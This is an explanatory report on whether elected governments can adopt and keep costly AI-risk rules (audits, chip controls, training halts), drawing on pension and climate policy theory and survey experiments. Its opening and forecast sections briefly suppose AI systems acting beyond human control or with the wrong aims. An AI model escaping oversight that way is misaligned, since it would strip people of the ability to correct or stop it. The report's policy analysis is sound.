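# Can Democracies Sustain Costly Policies Against Long-Horizon AI Risks?

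## What the question asks and which AI policies it concerns

Many researchers, including some at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, think these systems could do severe harm. A system might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or it might act on its own in ways that nobody can stop. Governments can lower these risks with rules, but the rules impose burdens as soon as they take effect. Developers have to pay for tests and paperwork, chipmakers can lose customers, and patients can wait longer for drugs that a better model might have helped find. The benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened anyway. The question is whether elected governments, which face voters every few years, can adopt such rules and keep them in place.

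Political scientists have studied similar bargains for decades, mostly over pensions, energy and the climate. Most of what is known about the question comes from their work, as do the terms used to discuss it.

### Costs now, benefits later

The central term, *policy investment*, comes from the political scientist Alan Jacobs. In *The Politics of When*, Jacobs (2008) used it for a choice that imposes near-term costs but avoids greater long-term losses. For a whole country, that means a policy that imposes costs on society now in return for larger social benefits later.

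Pensions are an everyday example of a long-horizon problem. Suppose actuaries can foresee that in thirty years there will be too few workers to support the retired. The government can raise contributions today and let a surplus build up, or it can wait. Social Security, the American state pension, is at a late stage of this problem. Its reserves are projected to run out in 2034, and its tax income would then cover about 83% of promised benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), fully closing the shortfall would take an extra 4.25 percentage points of payroll tax if Congress acted in 2026, and 4.90 points if it waited until 2034. On a wage of $60,000, that is $2,550 a year against $2,940, shared between worker and employer. Waiting costs more because fewer years and fewer generations are left to share the burden, as the Social Security Administration's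 *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) explains, using the programme's official abbreviation.

Even here, the return on such an investment can only be forecast. Waiting eight years would add 0.65 points to the cost of repair, but the estimated cost of immediate repair had already risen almost as much in a single year, from 3.65 to 4.25 points. It rose mainly because the trustees now expect fewer births and fewer immigrants and because a 2025 tax law cut the programme's income. Jacobs notes that after Congress raised payroll taxes and trimmed benefits in 1983, forecasters expected the system to stay solvent until 2060. Forecasters now expect it to stay solvent only until 2034.

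A government can also respond to a long-term problem without investing. Britain's pension reform of 1986 roughly halved planned spending on earnings-related pensions by 2033, but most of the cuts were phased in slowly and took full effect only in 2010. Few people lost money at the time, and future pensioners bore the loss. Jacobs calls this delayed redistribution, which moves a future burden from one group to another and does little to shrink it. Similarly, an AI law whose duties all start after the next election carries little political risk for the legislators who pass it, so it is weak evidence that a government will accept burdens now to make people safer later.

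### Adopting a policy, keeping it and enforcing it

To sustain a policy, a democracy must do three things: adopt it, keep it in force under later governments, and enforce it at full strength. *Durability* here means survival and enforcement together, not adoption. The word needs a definition because scholars use it loosely. Jordan, in *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, complains of a lack of clarity about both what it means and how to recognise it in practice.

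Most books on reform stop at adoption, but the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened afterward to American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, welfare and government purchasing, among others. In *Reforms at Risk*, he argues that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and put a new one in its place. He told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that opponents can still repeal a policy or gradually weaken it after it is enacted.

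Erosion is harder to see than repeal, which happens in public, and AI policies can erode in several ways. A law may require companies to report dangerous incidents to an agency that has no staff to read the reports. A rule may cover only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the rule will not cover them, even though its text has not changed. A government may also promise a halt once a model reaches some level of danger, then find that model too valuable to stop. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, because the plan that is best for the government today is no longer best for it when the time comes to carry it out.

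### Three classes of AI policy, by who pays

In *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, a review of the research, Ogami (2024) explains that any policy investment requires deciding how much society gives up now and which people give it up. AI policies differ enormously on both.

**Safety plans, incident reports and audits** are the cheapest of these policies. They apply to developers of *frontier models*, the most capable models at the time. A developer must publish how it will test and guard its models, report serious incidents to a public body and, under the stricter versions, let outside auditors check whether it does what it promised. The developer covers the staff time and fees and gives up some secrecy, while its customers barely notice. These rules target harms that a company could have foreseen but that happen because nobody checked, or because somebody checked and kept quiet.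 An example is the release of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Disclosure doesn't stop a release by itself, but it gives officials, courts and journalists information they can act on.

**Limits on chips and training computation** cost more, and the cost lands on fewer firms. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which gives governments something physical to control. *Export controls* require permission to supply advanced chips, or access to them, to foreign buyers. A *compute threshold* brings a model under a rule once its training passes a set amount of computation, and a government could go further and cap the amount outright. Chipmakers and cloud companies lose sales, foreign buyers lose access, and a domestic cap would hit the developers at home too. Export controls are meant to keep the most powerful systems from rival armed forces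 and from developers who take no precautions. A cap would be meant to stop models from outrunning anyone's ability to test them. (Governments also like export controls for reasons of trade and military advantage, so support for them is not all support for safety.)

**Limits or a halt on frontier models** are by far the most expensive of these policies. A government would forbid or postpone training or releasing models above some level of ability, perhaps until developers could show that the models were safe. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether to slow or pause progress before AI systems start improving themselves faster and faster and far surpass human abilities. Smith doubts that this is the right thing to argue about. Daniel Kokotajlo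 of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios, says on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose control within a couple of years to AI systems with the wrong aims (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

A halt would cost developers and their investors much of what they have staked. Everyone else would forgo any benefits that better models would have brought to medicine, science or their own work, and a country that halted alone might let one that did not take the lead. The classes of policy require such different sacrifices that success with one is little evidence of success with another. For example, a legislature's vote to require incident reports is almost no evidence of whether it would stop a training run.

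### In what sense the risk is long-horizon

*The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) defines a long-term policy problem as one that lasts at least a human generation, involves deep uncertainty and has the character of a *public good*, meaning that people benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it. Sprinz and Tørstad have the climate in mind, but AI risk clearly has the last two features.

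Social Security's actuaries publish the size of the program's long-term shortfall every year to a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate with that precision the chance that an AI system helps to start an epidemic, or how much a given rule would lower it. Success is also invisible, because when an audit finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, voters see what the rule cost but not the disaster it prevented. Incident reports may help a little by recording near misses.

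A rule that prevents an engineered epidemic provides a public good. It protects people in every country, while the firms and customers of one country pay for it. Some of those people are not yet born. Ogami cites the philosopher Simon Caney's observation that future people are powerless because they cannot vote, campaign or protest. This matters most for harms that would be permanent, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of control, and less for a cyberattack next year, whose victims can already vote.

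### Forecasts that bring the danger close

AI fits poorly with the remaining feature, a span of at least a generation, because many forecasts are now short. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028 at 50% in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was the other guest in Patel's episode with Kokotajlo, published on 27 November 2026. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, meaning Erdil thinks it as likely as not to have happened by then.

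The two figures measure different things. Legg, as The Decoder reports, defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which could also do things such as develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. Erdil's standard is probably higher than either. In an older interview with Patel, he used the automation of remote work to mean automating "literally everything" that can be done remotely, and he expected that to take about thirty years. If he still means something that strict, a person could accept both figures, because an AI might do most of what an ordinary office worker does in 2027 while people still do plenty of jobs in 2035.

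Neither number is a forecast of danger. The closest the Patel episode comes to such a forecast is the chance that AIs doing AI research set off an intelligence explosion before 2029, producing systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts this at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AIs doing this research with a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up their own progress for long; Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence. They also disagree about how such systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice.

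Other well-placed people have also shortened their forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, though earlier that year Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected too little, while company leaders had mostly expected slightly too much. This record is a good reason to take short forecasts of AI ability seriously, even when they come from the industry,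 but it is much weaker evidence about whether capable systems will be hard to control.

Even Erdil's date of 2040 is only fourteen years away, well short of a generation. But the policy may still have to last a generation, because the danger does not end when a powerful system arrives. Rules against misuse or loss of control would have to stay in force for as long as such systems exist.

How much a near date helps depends on why voters resist policy investments, and scholars disagree about that. Ogami sets out two positions. Dennis Thompson blames a natural human preference for the immediate over the distant. Jonathan Boston and Graham Smith give more weight to uncertainty, including doubt that a policy will work or that governments will keep their promises. Short forecasts should make AI policy easier if Thompson is right, because the benefits come soon. They help much less if Boston and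 Smith are right, because a voter who doubts that the danger is real, or that the rule would prevent it, has the same doubts about 2028 as about 2060. For a danger that falls within one or two terms of office, uncertainty is the bigger obstacle, because the delay is too short for voters to discount much. Removing that uncertainty would not guarantee action, though. The Social Security shortfall is eight years away and about as well measured as any future problem can be, but Congress has still not closed it, because somebody would have to pay a visible tax.

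The date also changes which test matters most. If Legg's forecast is right, a law that phases in over three years will take full effect late, so quick adoption and immediate enforcement matter most. If Erdil's is right, a law passed now has to survive the results of three US presidential elections before 2040.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Theory comes first because it gives reasons to expect one outcome or another. Jacobs, for instance, argues that governments need some protection from angry voters before they will invest, but that this protection alone is not enough. He tests the idea on a handful of pension reforms, so other explanations remain possible. Survey experiments can isolate a cause much better, because researchers describe a policy to randomly chosen groups, vary one detail, such as the date of the benefit, and compare the answers. But respondents do not have to pay the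 hypothetical tax they accept, and they have not faced a long lobbying campaign against it.

Statistical comparisons cover what governments did across many countries or years, but what they count is often a weak measure. In a review of 57 studies, Ogami cites one that found democracies passed markedly fewer climate laws in election years and another that found no clear effect of election years on carbon dioxide emissions. Both can be true, because the number of laws passed measures adoption, while emissions depend on much else. Historical cases follow a policy through all three tests, sometimes over decades, and show which groups fought each other over it. But lessons from pensions and climate policy may not apply well to AI, because pensions pay identifiable people and a carbon price raises revenue that a government can hand out, while a rule that prevents an AI disaster does neither.

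The remaining evidence is the record of AI policy itself: laws, chip controls, polls and elections. It is the only evidence directly about AI policy, but most of the rules have existed for less than one presidential term. That is long enough to show who supported and opposed them, but not whether they will last.

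## Theories of when governments accept costs now for later benefits

Some governments raise taxes to head off problems decades away, which seems to be against their own interest because the voters who pay can remove them from office long before anyone benefits. *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs 2011) argues that a government makes this kind of policy investment only if it is electorally safe, expects a large long-term return for society, and has the institutional capacity to impose costs on organised groups that would rather pass them to others.

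### Safety, returns and capacity

*Electoral safety* is how far a government can impose a cost without expecting to lose office for it. Jacobs attributes the electoral risk to voters' limited attention. Most people have little time for politics and notice a policy when it affects them directly. They can see a higher payroll tax on next month's payslip, but nothing shows them that the tax prevented a pension shortfall. Voters who would have accepted the tax in return for secure pensions may therefore notice only the tax.

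Governments can impose costs at less electoral risk when the opposition is too weak to profit from public anger, a crisis makes the cost look justified, or the cost is hard to trace to anyone's decision. Voters' inattention can also help if they overlook the cost as well as the benefit. Jacobs adds that a disaster or a conspicuous policy failure makes a distant threat visible, and politicians can then defend the cost of dealing with it much more easily.

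A safe government still has to believe that the sacrifice will bring later benefits, which is hard to predict because a long-term policy's effects depend on decades of economic change, new technology and other people's decisions. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) restates the condition as general agreement among political elites that the policy will deliver and that the risk of failure is low. It counts the opportunism of later politicians as one such risk. Any finance minister short of money would be tempted to raid a pension fund that took thirty years to fill, so the fund's designers have to convince people today that nobody will.

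The obstacle to *institutional capacity* is that organized groups may prefer to shift future costs onto others rather than pay now to reduce them. Unions, employers' federations and industry associations do have reason to support long-term policies, since they employ people to follow policy and care little about the date of the next election. Suppose employers can see that their pension contributions will climb steeply in twenty years. They should agree to pay somewhat more now if that would spare them a much larger bill later and no other use of the money would earn more. But it is cheaper for them to get the government to cut the pensions of people who will retire in twenty years, because they then avoid the future bill without paying anything now.

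Jacobs expects groups to prefer this kind of delayed redistribution whenever they can get it. In his examples, an industry short of skilled workers asks for looser immigration rules instead of paying for training, and a taxpayers' association asks for budget rules that force spending cuts later instead of paying down debt today.

Groups therefore accept an investment mainly when they cannot push the problem onto someone else. Jacobs takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a group large enough to include much of society gains little from redistribution, because its own members bear much of the damage. Jacobs adds the effect of *veto points*, which are political institutions, such as a second chamber or a court, where opponents can block a change. When there are many veto points, the future pensioners have allies who can stop the cut, so the employers must choose between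 paying now and paying more later. If one disciplined party controls every institution, its allies can shift the costs to its opponents.

### Why electoral safety is only part of the story

Older theories focus almost entirely on elections. In the standard model of the *political business cycle*, voters judge a government on its past performance, and the economist William Nordhaus concluded that a democracy of such voters would make decisions "biased against future generations". If that model were complete, no government would ever accept costs now for later benefits. In models where voters correctly foresee the future, every government has a reason to do so. Neither kind of model explains why some governments do and others don't.

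Jacobs argues that electoral safety gives a government room to choose but doesn't determine what it chooses. Margaret Thatcher's government was much safer in 1986 than the American presidents who reformed Social Security in 1977 and 1983, but the Americans imposed by far the larger immediate costs. Jacobs predicts that a safe government will choose delayed redistribution if its allies can easily shift the burden, and will invest if they can't and the return is good. If a government is unsafe and nobody can shift the burden, Jacobs expects it to do nothing.

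Jacobs argues that the common view that veto points make any painful reform harder fits redistribution best. Redistribution has outright losers, who will use every veto they have. The people who pay for an investment may also gain from it later, in which case they have less reason to block it.

Jacobs's reply depends on the problem coming back to those who block a solution. Pensions meet this condition because employers and workers pay into the system for decades. But a factory's emissions warm the whole planet, so its owner gets only a tiny share of the benefit of cutting them. Closing off other ways to shift the burden gives the owner no reason to accept the cost, because doing nothing already shifts the burden to others. For public goods of this sort, which include protection from an engineered epidemic, more veto points may just give opponents more chances to block action.

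Jacobs's conditions also conflict with each other. A single party with a large, disciplined majority has plenty of electoral safety, but it also faces the fewest obstacles to shifting the burden onto its opponents. Governments that are electorally safe but whose allies cannot shift the burden may therefore be fairly rare.

Jacobs calls protection from voters necessary for investment, so one clear case of a government investing heavily while at risk of losing office would refute him. Boston makes the weaker claim that investment is less likely when a condition is missing, which is easier to defend but harder to test. Jacobs tested the theory on pension policy in four countries (Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States), so the weaker version seems better to apply to other subjects.

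### Promises that governments have reason to break

Jacobs mostly explains why governments adopt policies, while time inconsistency concerns what happens after adoption. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the problem its classic statement in 1977, and a flood plain is a standard illustration. A government that wants nobody to build on the plain announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believe the announcement, they stay away and the policy costs nothing. But once a town stands there, the government's best course is to protect it, and builders know this, so they build. The promise fails because everyone can foresee that the government will not want to keep it, even though its values and information have not changed.

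Costly long-term policies have a similar weakness. Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), in *Institutions and Climate Change*, review why a government might announce an ambitious climate target and later abandon it. The reasons include lobbying, budget pressure, impatience, a change of party and the wish to shield consumers from a jump in energy prices. A new government that drops a policy it never wanted is not strictly being inconsistent, but for a company deciding whether to build a wind farm, this is just as bad as a government reversing its own policy.

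Firms that expect a policy to be reversed invest less in equipment that pays off only if the policy lasts. Fewer firms then have a stake in the policy, which makes it easier to reverse. The effect on investment can be large. For example, an American state regulator can cut the return it allows an electricity company after the company has built its power lines. Campos and colleagues cite an estimate by Lim and Yurukoglu that a credible promise not to do this would raise the companies' long-run capital by 59%. The estimate comes from a model of one industry, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size elsewhere.

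### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs society 10 a year for five years and averts a loss of 100 in year six, but only if it is still in force then. At the end of each of the five years, the government decides whether to keep it. Repealing it early saves the remaining costs but forfeits the whole benefit.

Let *p* be the chance that the rule survives each decision. The expected benefit is $100p^5$. Society bears the first year's cost of 10 for certain, the second year's only if the rule survives the first decision, and so on, so the expected cost is $10(1+p+p^2+p^3+p^4)$.

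| Chance of surviving each decision | Chance of surviving all five | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 59% | 59 | 41 |
| 80% | 33% | 33 | 34 |
| 70% | 17% | 17 | 28 |

The rule breaks even at just over 80%. The danger, the yearly cost and the rule's effectiveness are the same in every row, so whether the rule is worth adopting depends only on its expected durability. A legislator who thinks a rule will probably not last can reasonably vote against it, even while agreeing with its supporters about everything else.

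Durability matters this much because the whole benefit arrives at the end. If the rule instead prevented a loss of 20 in each of the five years, each year's benefit would exceed that year's cost, and the rule would be worth having at any survival rate.

The rule also becomes more worthwhile the longer it survives. With a 70% chance of surviving each decision, it is not worth starting. But once it has survived two decisions, the expected remaining cost is 22 and the expected benefit is 34, so it is worth keeping. A government that cared only about society's total, and made all five decisions itself, would never stop halfway. The 30% risk of repeal must therefore come from something else, such as a new governing party or a lobby that bears most of the cost.

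The obvious remedy is to raise *p* by writing the policy into a constitution or handing it to an independent body, as many governments have done by letting central banks set interest rates. Campos and colleagues conclude that such devices make reversal harder but cannot stop a determined government. They also find the comparison with central banks imperfect, because a central bank has a single numerical target and soon learns whether it is meeting it, while climate policy runs for decades under deep uncertainty.

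Locking in a policy can be wasteful if the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose there is an even chance that the loss of 100 was never coming, and that the government will find out after two years. A locked-in rule then costs 50 for an expected benefit of 50. A rule that the government drops only if it learns there is no danger costs 35 on average for the same benefit, a net gain of 15. But opponents of the rule will say there is no danger whether or not that is true. One compromise is to fix the goal and let the means change. Campos and colleagues credit this approach for the durability of the European Union's climate policy, in which 81% of the instruments adopted since 1992 remain in force.

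### Three formal models

*The Political Economics of Green Transitions* (Besley and Persson, 2023) explains how a society can get stuck with a polluting technology even though its total welfare would be higher with a clean one. In the model, consumers hold either "green" or "brown" values, and firms use either clean or dirty methods. Clean firms earn more when more consumers want clean goods, and holding green values is more rewarding when there are more clean goods to buy.

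The advantage of holding green values is $\delta_0+\delta_1\mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of consumers who hold them. Because $\delta_0$ is negative and $\delta_1$ is positive, the advantage is positive only when $\mu$ is above a critical share, $-\delta_0/\delta_1$. If the critical share is 30%, a society that starts at 35% goes green without help, while one that starts at 25% gradually loses all its green consumers.

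Besley and Persson then add elections. Two parties compete for votes by proposing taxes and subsidies, and both end up proposing the ones that maximise society's current welfare, counting the damage from pollution. This lowers the critical share and sometimes removes the trap. The trap can remain because firms choose next year's technology according to the taxes they expect next year. Today's politicians would like those taxes to be higher but can't bind the government that will set them. In an earlier version of the paper, Besley and Persson (2022) give the example of Donald Trump withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement that Barack Obama had signed.

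Well-organised polluters make the trap worse in this model, while activism and moral concern make escape more likely. A grant to firms that switch to clean technology helps more, because it changes how they will produce next year whoever wins the election and so requires no promise about the future. If pollution does enough harm, a large grant removes the trap. Campos and colleagues summarise the model as saying that escape requires either a large outside shock or institutions that bind governments, but they omit the grant.

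The basic model covers a single country and assumes that pollution does harm only in the period when it occurs. Besley and Persson warn that when the harm is global, national governments may have much weaker reasons to act. Campos and colleagues add that the predictions of such models remain largely untested.

In the basic model, the taxes a party sets today do not constrain its successor. *Political Competition, Path Dependence, and the Strategy of Sustainable Energy Transitions* (Aklin and Urpelainen 2013) models governments that can constrain their successors and know they may be replaced. A "green" government can lock in its policy by creating constituencies for it. If a subsidy brings a thousand solar installers into business, for example, the next government risks upsetting a thousand firms by cutting it. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of political science textbooks,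 a "brown" government holds back support when political competition is strong to weaken the policy's momentum.

This seems to conflict with Jacobs, because it suggests that a government may do more for the long term when it fears defeat. Both accounts can be right if they apply to different policies. Subsidies give some people a benefit soon, whereas Jacobs is concerned with costs that voters feel soon. A green government that fears defeat would then choose subsidies and leave taxes to a government that is more secure in office.

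*All or nothing* (Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2020) models a government that announces a carbon tax before energy firms decide what to build. If the government cares about its revenue, or about the profits of groups that lobby it, it will want to depart from the announced tax once the firms have invested. Investors who foresee this will not trust the announcement of a moderate tax. When their expectations are correct, the only stable policies are no carbon tax and a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil energy.

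Which of the two prevails depends on the lobbying power of people who own land or fossil resources, not on that of fossil or renewable energy companies. Landowners matter because wind turbines, solar plants and bioenergy crops need a lot of land, which pushes up rents, according to *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy* from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

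The prediction is too strong if taken literally, since several countries have kept moderate carbon taxes for decades. But it shows why a moderate policy needs protection from later reversal, and the choice of policy instrument can provide some. Steckel told PIK that a tax on carbon-intensive investments would be less vulnerable to reversal than a tax on emissions. A likely reason is that a firm pays an investment tax before it builds, when it can still cancel the project.

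### Friends, enemies and the need to keep winning

*Policy feedback* is the way a policy, once in force, creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. After the American Civil War, pensions for Union veterans increased the membership of the Grand Army of the Republic, the largest veterans' organisation, which set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. Officials who run a policy can also defend it. During the Second World War, Social Security had few pensioners to defend it, but its expert administrators helped protect it from cuts.

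Feedback can also weaken a policy. An organised group may find that a law costs it more than it expected, or politicians may find they can win votes by telling people what they stand to lose from it. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that scholars have given too little attention to when a reform changes politics enough to become entrenched.

In the worked example, helpful feedback means that *p* rises with time. Suppose the rule has a 70% chance of surviving its first decision, then 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%. Its chance of lasting is now 47%, compared with 17% when every decision carries the same 30% risk. The expected benefit of 47 exceeds the expected cost of 32, so the rule becomes worth adopting. But this only happens if somebody gains from the rule early and knows it. That is difficult for a rule that prevents a disaster, because the people it saves never learn that it saved them.

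The political scientist Thomas Hale thinks that opponents of long-term policy start with an advantage. He told Maertens (2024), in *Governing long problems*, that people must act on long-term problems before they feel the effects, when the danger is uncertain and few voters care. Hale calls this the *early action paradox*. A passage from his book *Long Problems* (2024), which the blogger Milan reproduces in *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded*, follows a politician who tries to act early. The politician has to take up an obscure cause, persuade allies to put it ahead of more urgent ones, get it onto a crowded agenda, and then beat or buy off the opposition. The winners must then defend their gains permanently, because their opponents need to win only once.

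The arithmetic supports Hale's argument, since a policy with a 95% chance of surviving each attack has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty. But his asymmetry is strongest before a policy passes, when opponents can stop it at any one veto point. Afterward, the same second chamber or court can block a repeal. The asymmetry remains after passage for policies that lapse unless somebody acts, such as a law with an expiry date or an agency that needs a new budget every year. A defeat is also not final if a later government can restore the policy before much harm is done.

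Policies that survive can face a different problem, which Hale calls *institutional lag*. An institution must be hard to change to have any effect over decades, but the problem it addresses keeps changing. A rule can therefore survive every challenge but no longer fit the danger it was written to address.

### What the theories predict

Each of these theories implies something that researchers could find to be false.

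| Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Safe governments impose more short-term costs for long-term gains (Jacobs) | Governments that fear defeat invest just as much |
| Among safe governments, those whose allies can shift burdens invest less (Jacobs) | Safe governments with few veto points invest as much as those with many |
| People accept costs more readily if they trust the policy to last and to work (time inconsistency) | Greater confidence in a policy leaves support for it unchanged |
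| Grants for new technology succeed where taxes that depend on later governments fail (Besley and Persson) | Countries that rely on taxes alone switch just as fast |
| Governments that favour a policy use it to build a constituency before they lose office (Aklin and Urpelainen) | They build no constituency even when they expect to lose |
| Moderate carbon taxes that a government can change after firms have invested drift to zero or to prohibitive levels (Kalkuhl and colleagues) | Moderate taxes usually stay moderate |
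| Policies with early, organised beneficiaries last longer (policy feedback) | Such policies fall as often as others |

The most informative tests are of predictions on which the theories disagree, such as the effect of veto points. The standard view is that veto points reduce how many costly policies governments adopt, while Jacobs expects them to help when the groups that bear the costs would otherwise suffer from the problem themselves. Under either view, veto points could still protect a policy once it is in force, so a study of only adoption or only survival cannot establish their overall effect.

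Hale's argument and policy feedback theory differ on whether policies become less likely to fall as they age. If opponents keep attacking with the same strength, an old policy should be about as likely to fall in a given year as a new one. If policies gain defenders over time, as feedback theory predicts, the risk should decline. A declining risk would not prove that feedback was the cause, however, because the weakest policies fall first and the ones that remain were stronger from the start.

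## Survey experiments on whether voters will pay now for later benefits

If an ordinary poll finds that people who trust the government are more supportive of long-term policies, trust may not be the reason, because those people may also be richer or better educated. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning each respondent one version of a policy to read. With enough respondents, the groups resemble each other in everything except what they read. If one group supports the policy clearly more than another, the detail that varied is almost certainly the reason.

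Survey experiments are a good way to test the prediction that people accept costs more readily when they are confident that a policy will stay in force and deliver its promised benefits (*policy certainty*).

### What delay does to support

*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), by the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, was the first published study of public opinion to test directly whether the date of a policy's benefits changes support for it. A survey firm put their questions to representative samples of American adults in two waves in 2008. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008) describes the first wave, which had 1,067 respondents.

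Each respondent read a short briefing that said Social Security would run into financial trouble at a future date, when taxes would rise and benefits would fall, each by $300 a year in the standard version. The government could prevent this by immediately raising taxes and cutting benefits by much smaller amounts and saving the surplus. Respondents then read a reminder that the reform meant sacrifices now for workers and pensioners. Some read that the trouble was 5 years away, others 10 and others 40.

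Majorities opposed the reform on every question, and average support was 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Support was 10.1 points higher when the trouble was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. Support in the 10-year group was about halfway between the two, although the sample was too small to place it precisely. The 10.1-point gap was about as large as the one between people with and without a college degree. A real delay of 40 years might matter more, because many respondents did not believe the figure. Asked later when the trouble would start, the median respondent in the 40-year group said 20 years.

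Jacobs and Matthews (2013) summarise the finished study in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*. They report that support was nearly 20% higher when the benefits were 5 years away than when they were 40 years away. If they mean a relative difference, the gap is about seven points on the same scale.

If the benefit stays the same size, delay also lowers the reform's annual return, from about 15% when the wait is 5 years to about 2% when it is 40. Respondents might therefore have been reacting to the low return rather than to the wait itself. Jacobs and Matthews tested this by giving some respondents versions in which the benefit grew with the wait, keeping the return constant. Delay reduced support just as much. People reacted to the delay but apparently did not work out whether the benefit was large enough to make up for it.

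### Impatience or doubt

Voters might prefer an early benefit because they are impatient, because a distant benefit is easy to overlook, or because it might never arrive. Overlooking the benefit can't explain the results, because every version stated it several times and a summary stayed on the screen while people answered.

Jacobs and Matthews's *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* separates impatience from doubt about politicians by comparing whose support depended on the date of the benefit. If doubt is the cause, the date should matter most to people who don't trust the government with money. Among respondents who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money and had read nothing about the reform's chances of success, willingness to pay was 18.4 points higher for a benefit 5 years away than for one 40 years away. The date made no detectable difference among more trusting respondents.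 They spent about as long on the briefing as everyone else, so they were not simply skimming it.

If impatience were the explanation instead, the date of the benefit should matter more to older people, who have fewer years left to enjoy it, and to others who tend to be impatient. The finished study found little evidence of this. It also found little evidence that people wanted to postpone the cost because they expected to be better off later.

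The finding about trust is weaker than it looks, because researchers cannot assign trust at random. In the first wave, the effect of timing did not vary with people's scores on the standard three-question scale of trust in government, or with their answers to its questions about whether officials are crooked and whom the government serves. It varied only with their answers to the question about waste, and the result was clear only when the survey asked about willingness to pay. Researchers who try several combinations will sometimes find a strong pattern by luck, but Jacobs and Matthews report the same pattern for the finished study.

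Jacobs and Matthews also tried to reduce doubt by telling some respondents, chosen at random, that experts agreed the reform would work and that it was a "simple matter of bookkeeping". This reassurance significantly shrank the effect of timing in the finished study, although it had made no clear difference in the first wave. But it raised respondents' average rating of how likely the reform was to succeed by only 4 points out of 100. Jacobs and Matthews suggest that it may have discouraged people from even asking whether the reform would work.

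The evidence that doubt matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that impatience doesn't matter. Age is a rough proxy for impatience, and according to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, the standard survey measures of patience tend to also capture attitudes to risk.

### Who holds the money, and under what rules

A better test of policy certainty varies the reasons for doubt while keeping the date of the benefits fixed. Jacobs and Matthews did this in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), using three experiments with representative samples of Americans. They summarise the results in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (2015).

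In one experiment, participants read about crumbling roads and bridges and a proposal to repair them by raising the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon. Only the body that would manage the work varied. Support was a third higher when this was local government or the Army Corps of Engineers, a federal body that builds public works, than when it was Congress. (An increase from 30% to 40%, for example, would be a third.) Among conservatives, support doubled when local government replaced Congress. The researchers traced the overall difference to how far people trusted each body to keep its promises, though conservatives may prefer local government for other reasons.

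The remaining experiments varied the rules for spending the money. People were more willing to pay for policies as different as environmental protection and border control when the tax went into a trust fund, a separate account reserved for one purpose. Putting unelected, non-partisan officials in charge of the budget did little to reassure them.

Voters don't seem to give the government much credit in advance for setting up an independent body, which is a problem for the idea of using one to solve time inconsistency. The trust fund result is more encouraging but harder to apply to AI, because a rule that requires companies to test their models raises no money to put in a fund. A trust fund also doesn't remove all doubt, since Social Security already has one and respondents who distrusted the government with money were still much less willing to pay for distant benefits.

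### Experiments in other countries

Later researchers have mostly used *conjoint experiments*, in which respondents choose between two policies that differ in several features. Researchers set each feature at random so they can measure how much it affects a policy's chance of being chosen.

Christensen and Rapeli ran a survey experiment in Finland in 2019. About 830 people each made seven choices between policies on the environment, infrastructure, health, education or immigration. The benefits would arrive within 2 years, after 5 to 10 years, or after 20 to 30 years. As Ogami reports, people accepted a wait of 5 to 10 years, which is longer than an electoral cycle, but support dropped for the longest wait. That drop was 3.7 percentage points, while a large tax increase reduced support by about 19 points and a small one hardly at all.

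The policies also differed in how likely they were to work, and respondents preferred the more certain ones. The effect of delay may be small partly because these respondents, unlike the Americans, were often told that success was likely and had less need to guess whether a policy would work.

Christensen and Rapeli found no sign that trust in parliament, politicians and parties changed the effect of delay, and present this as a challenge to Jacobs and Matthews. The conflict is probably smaller than it seems, because general trust made no difference in the first American survey either, and the Finnish survey had no question about waste. Its high-trust group also had only 87 respondents, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

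Delay mattered more in a British survey that tested longer waits. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people to choose between policies that would save between 500 and 100,000 lives at different costs and dates. Among people aged 55 and over, a policy that would save lives in 50 years was 19 percentage points less likely to be chosen than one that would save them in 10. At 100 years, the gap was 32 points.

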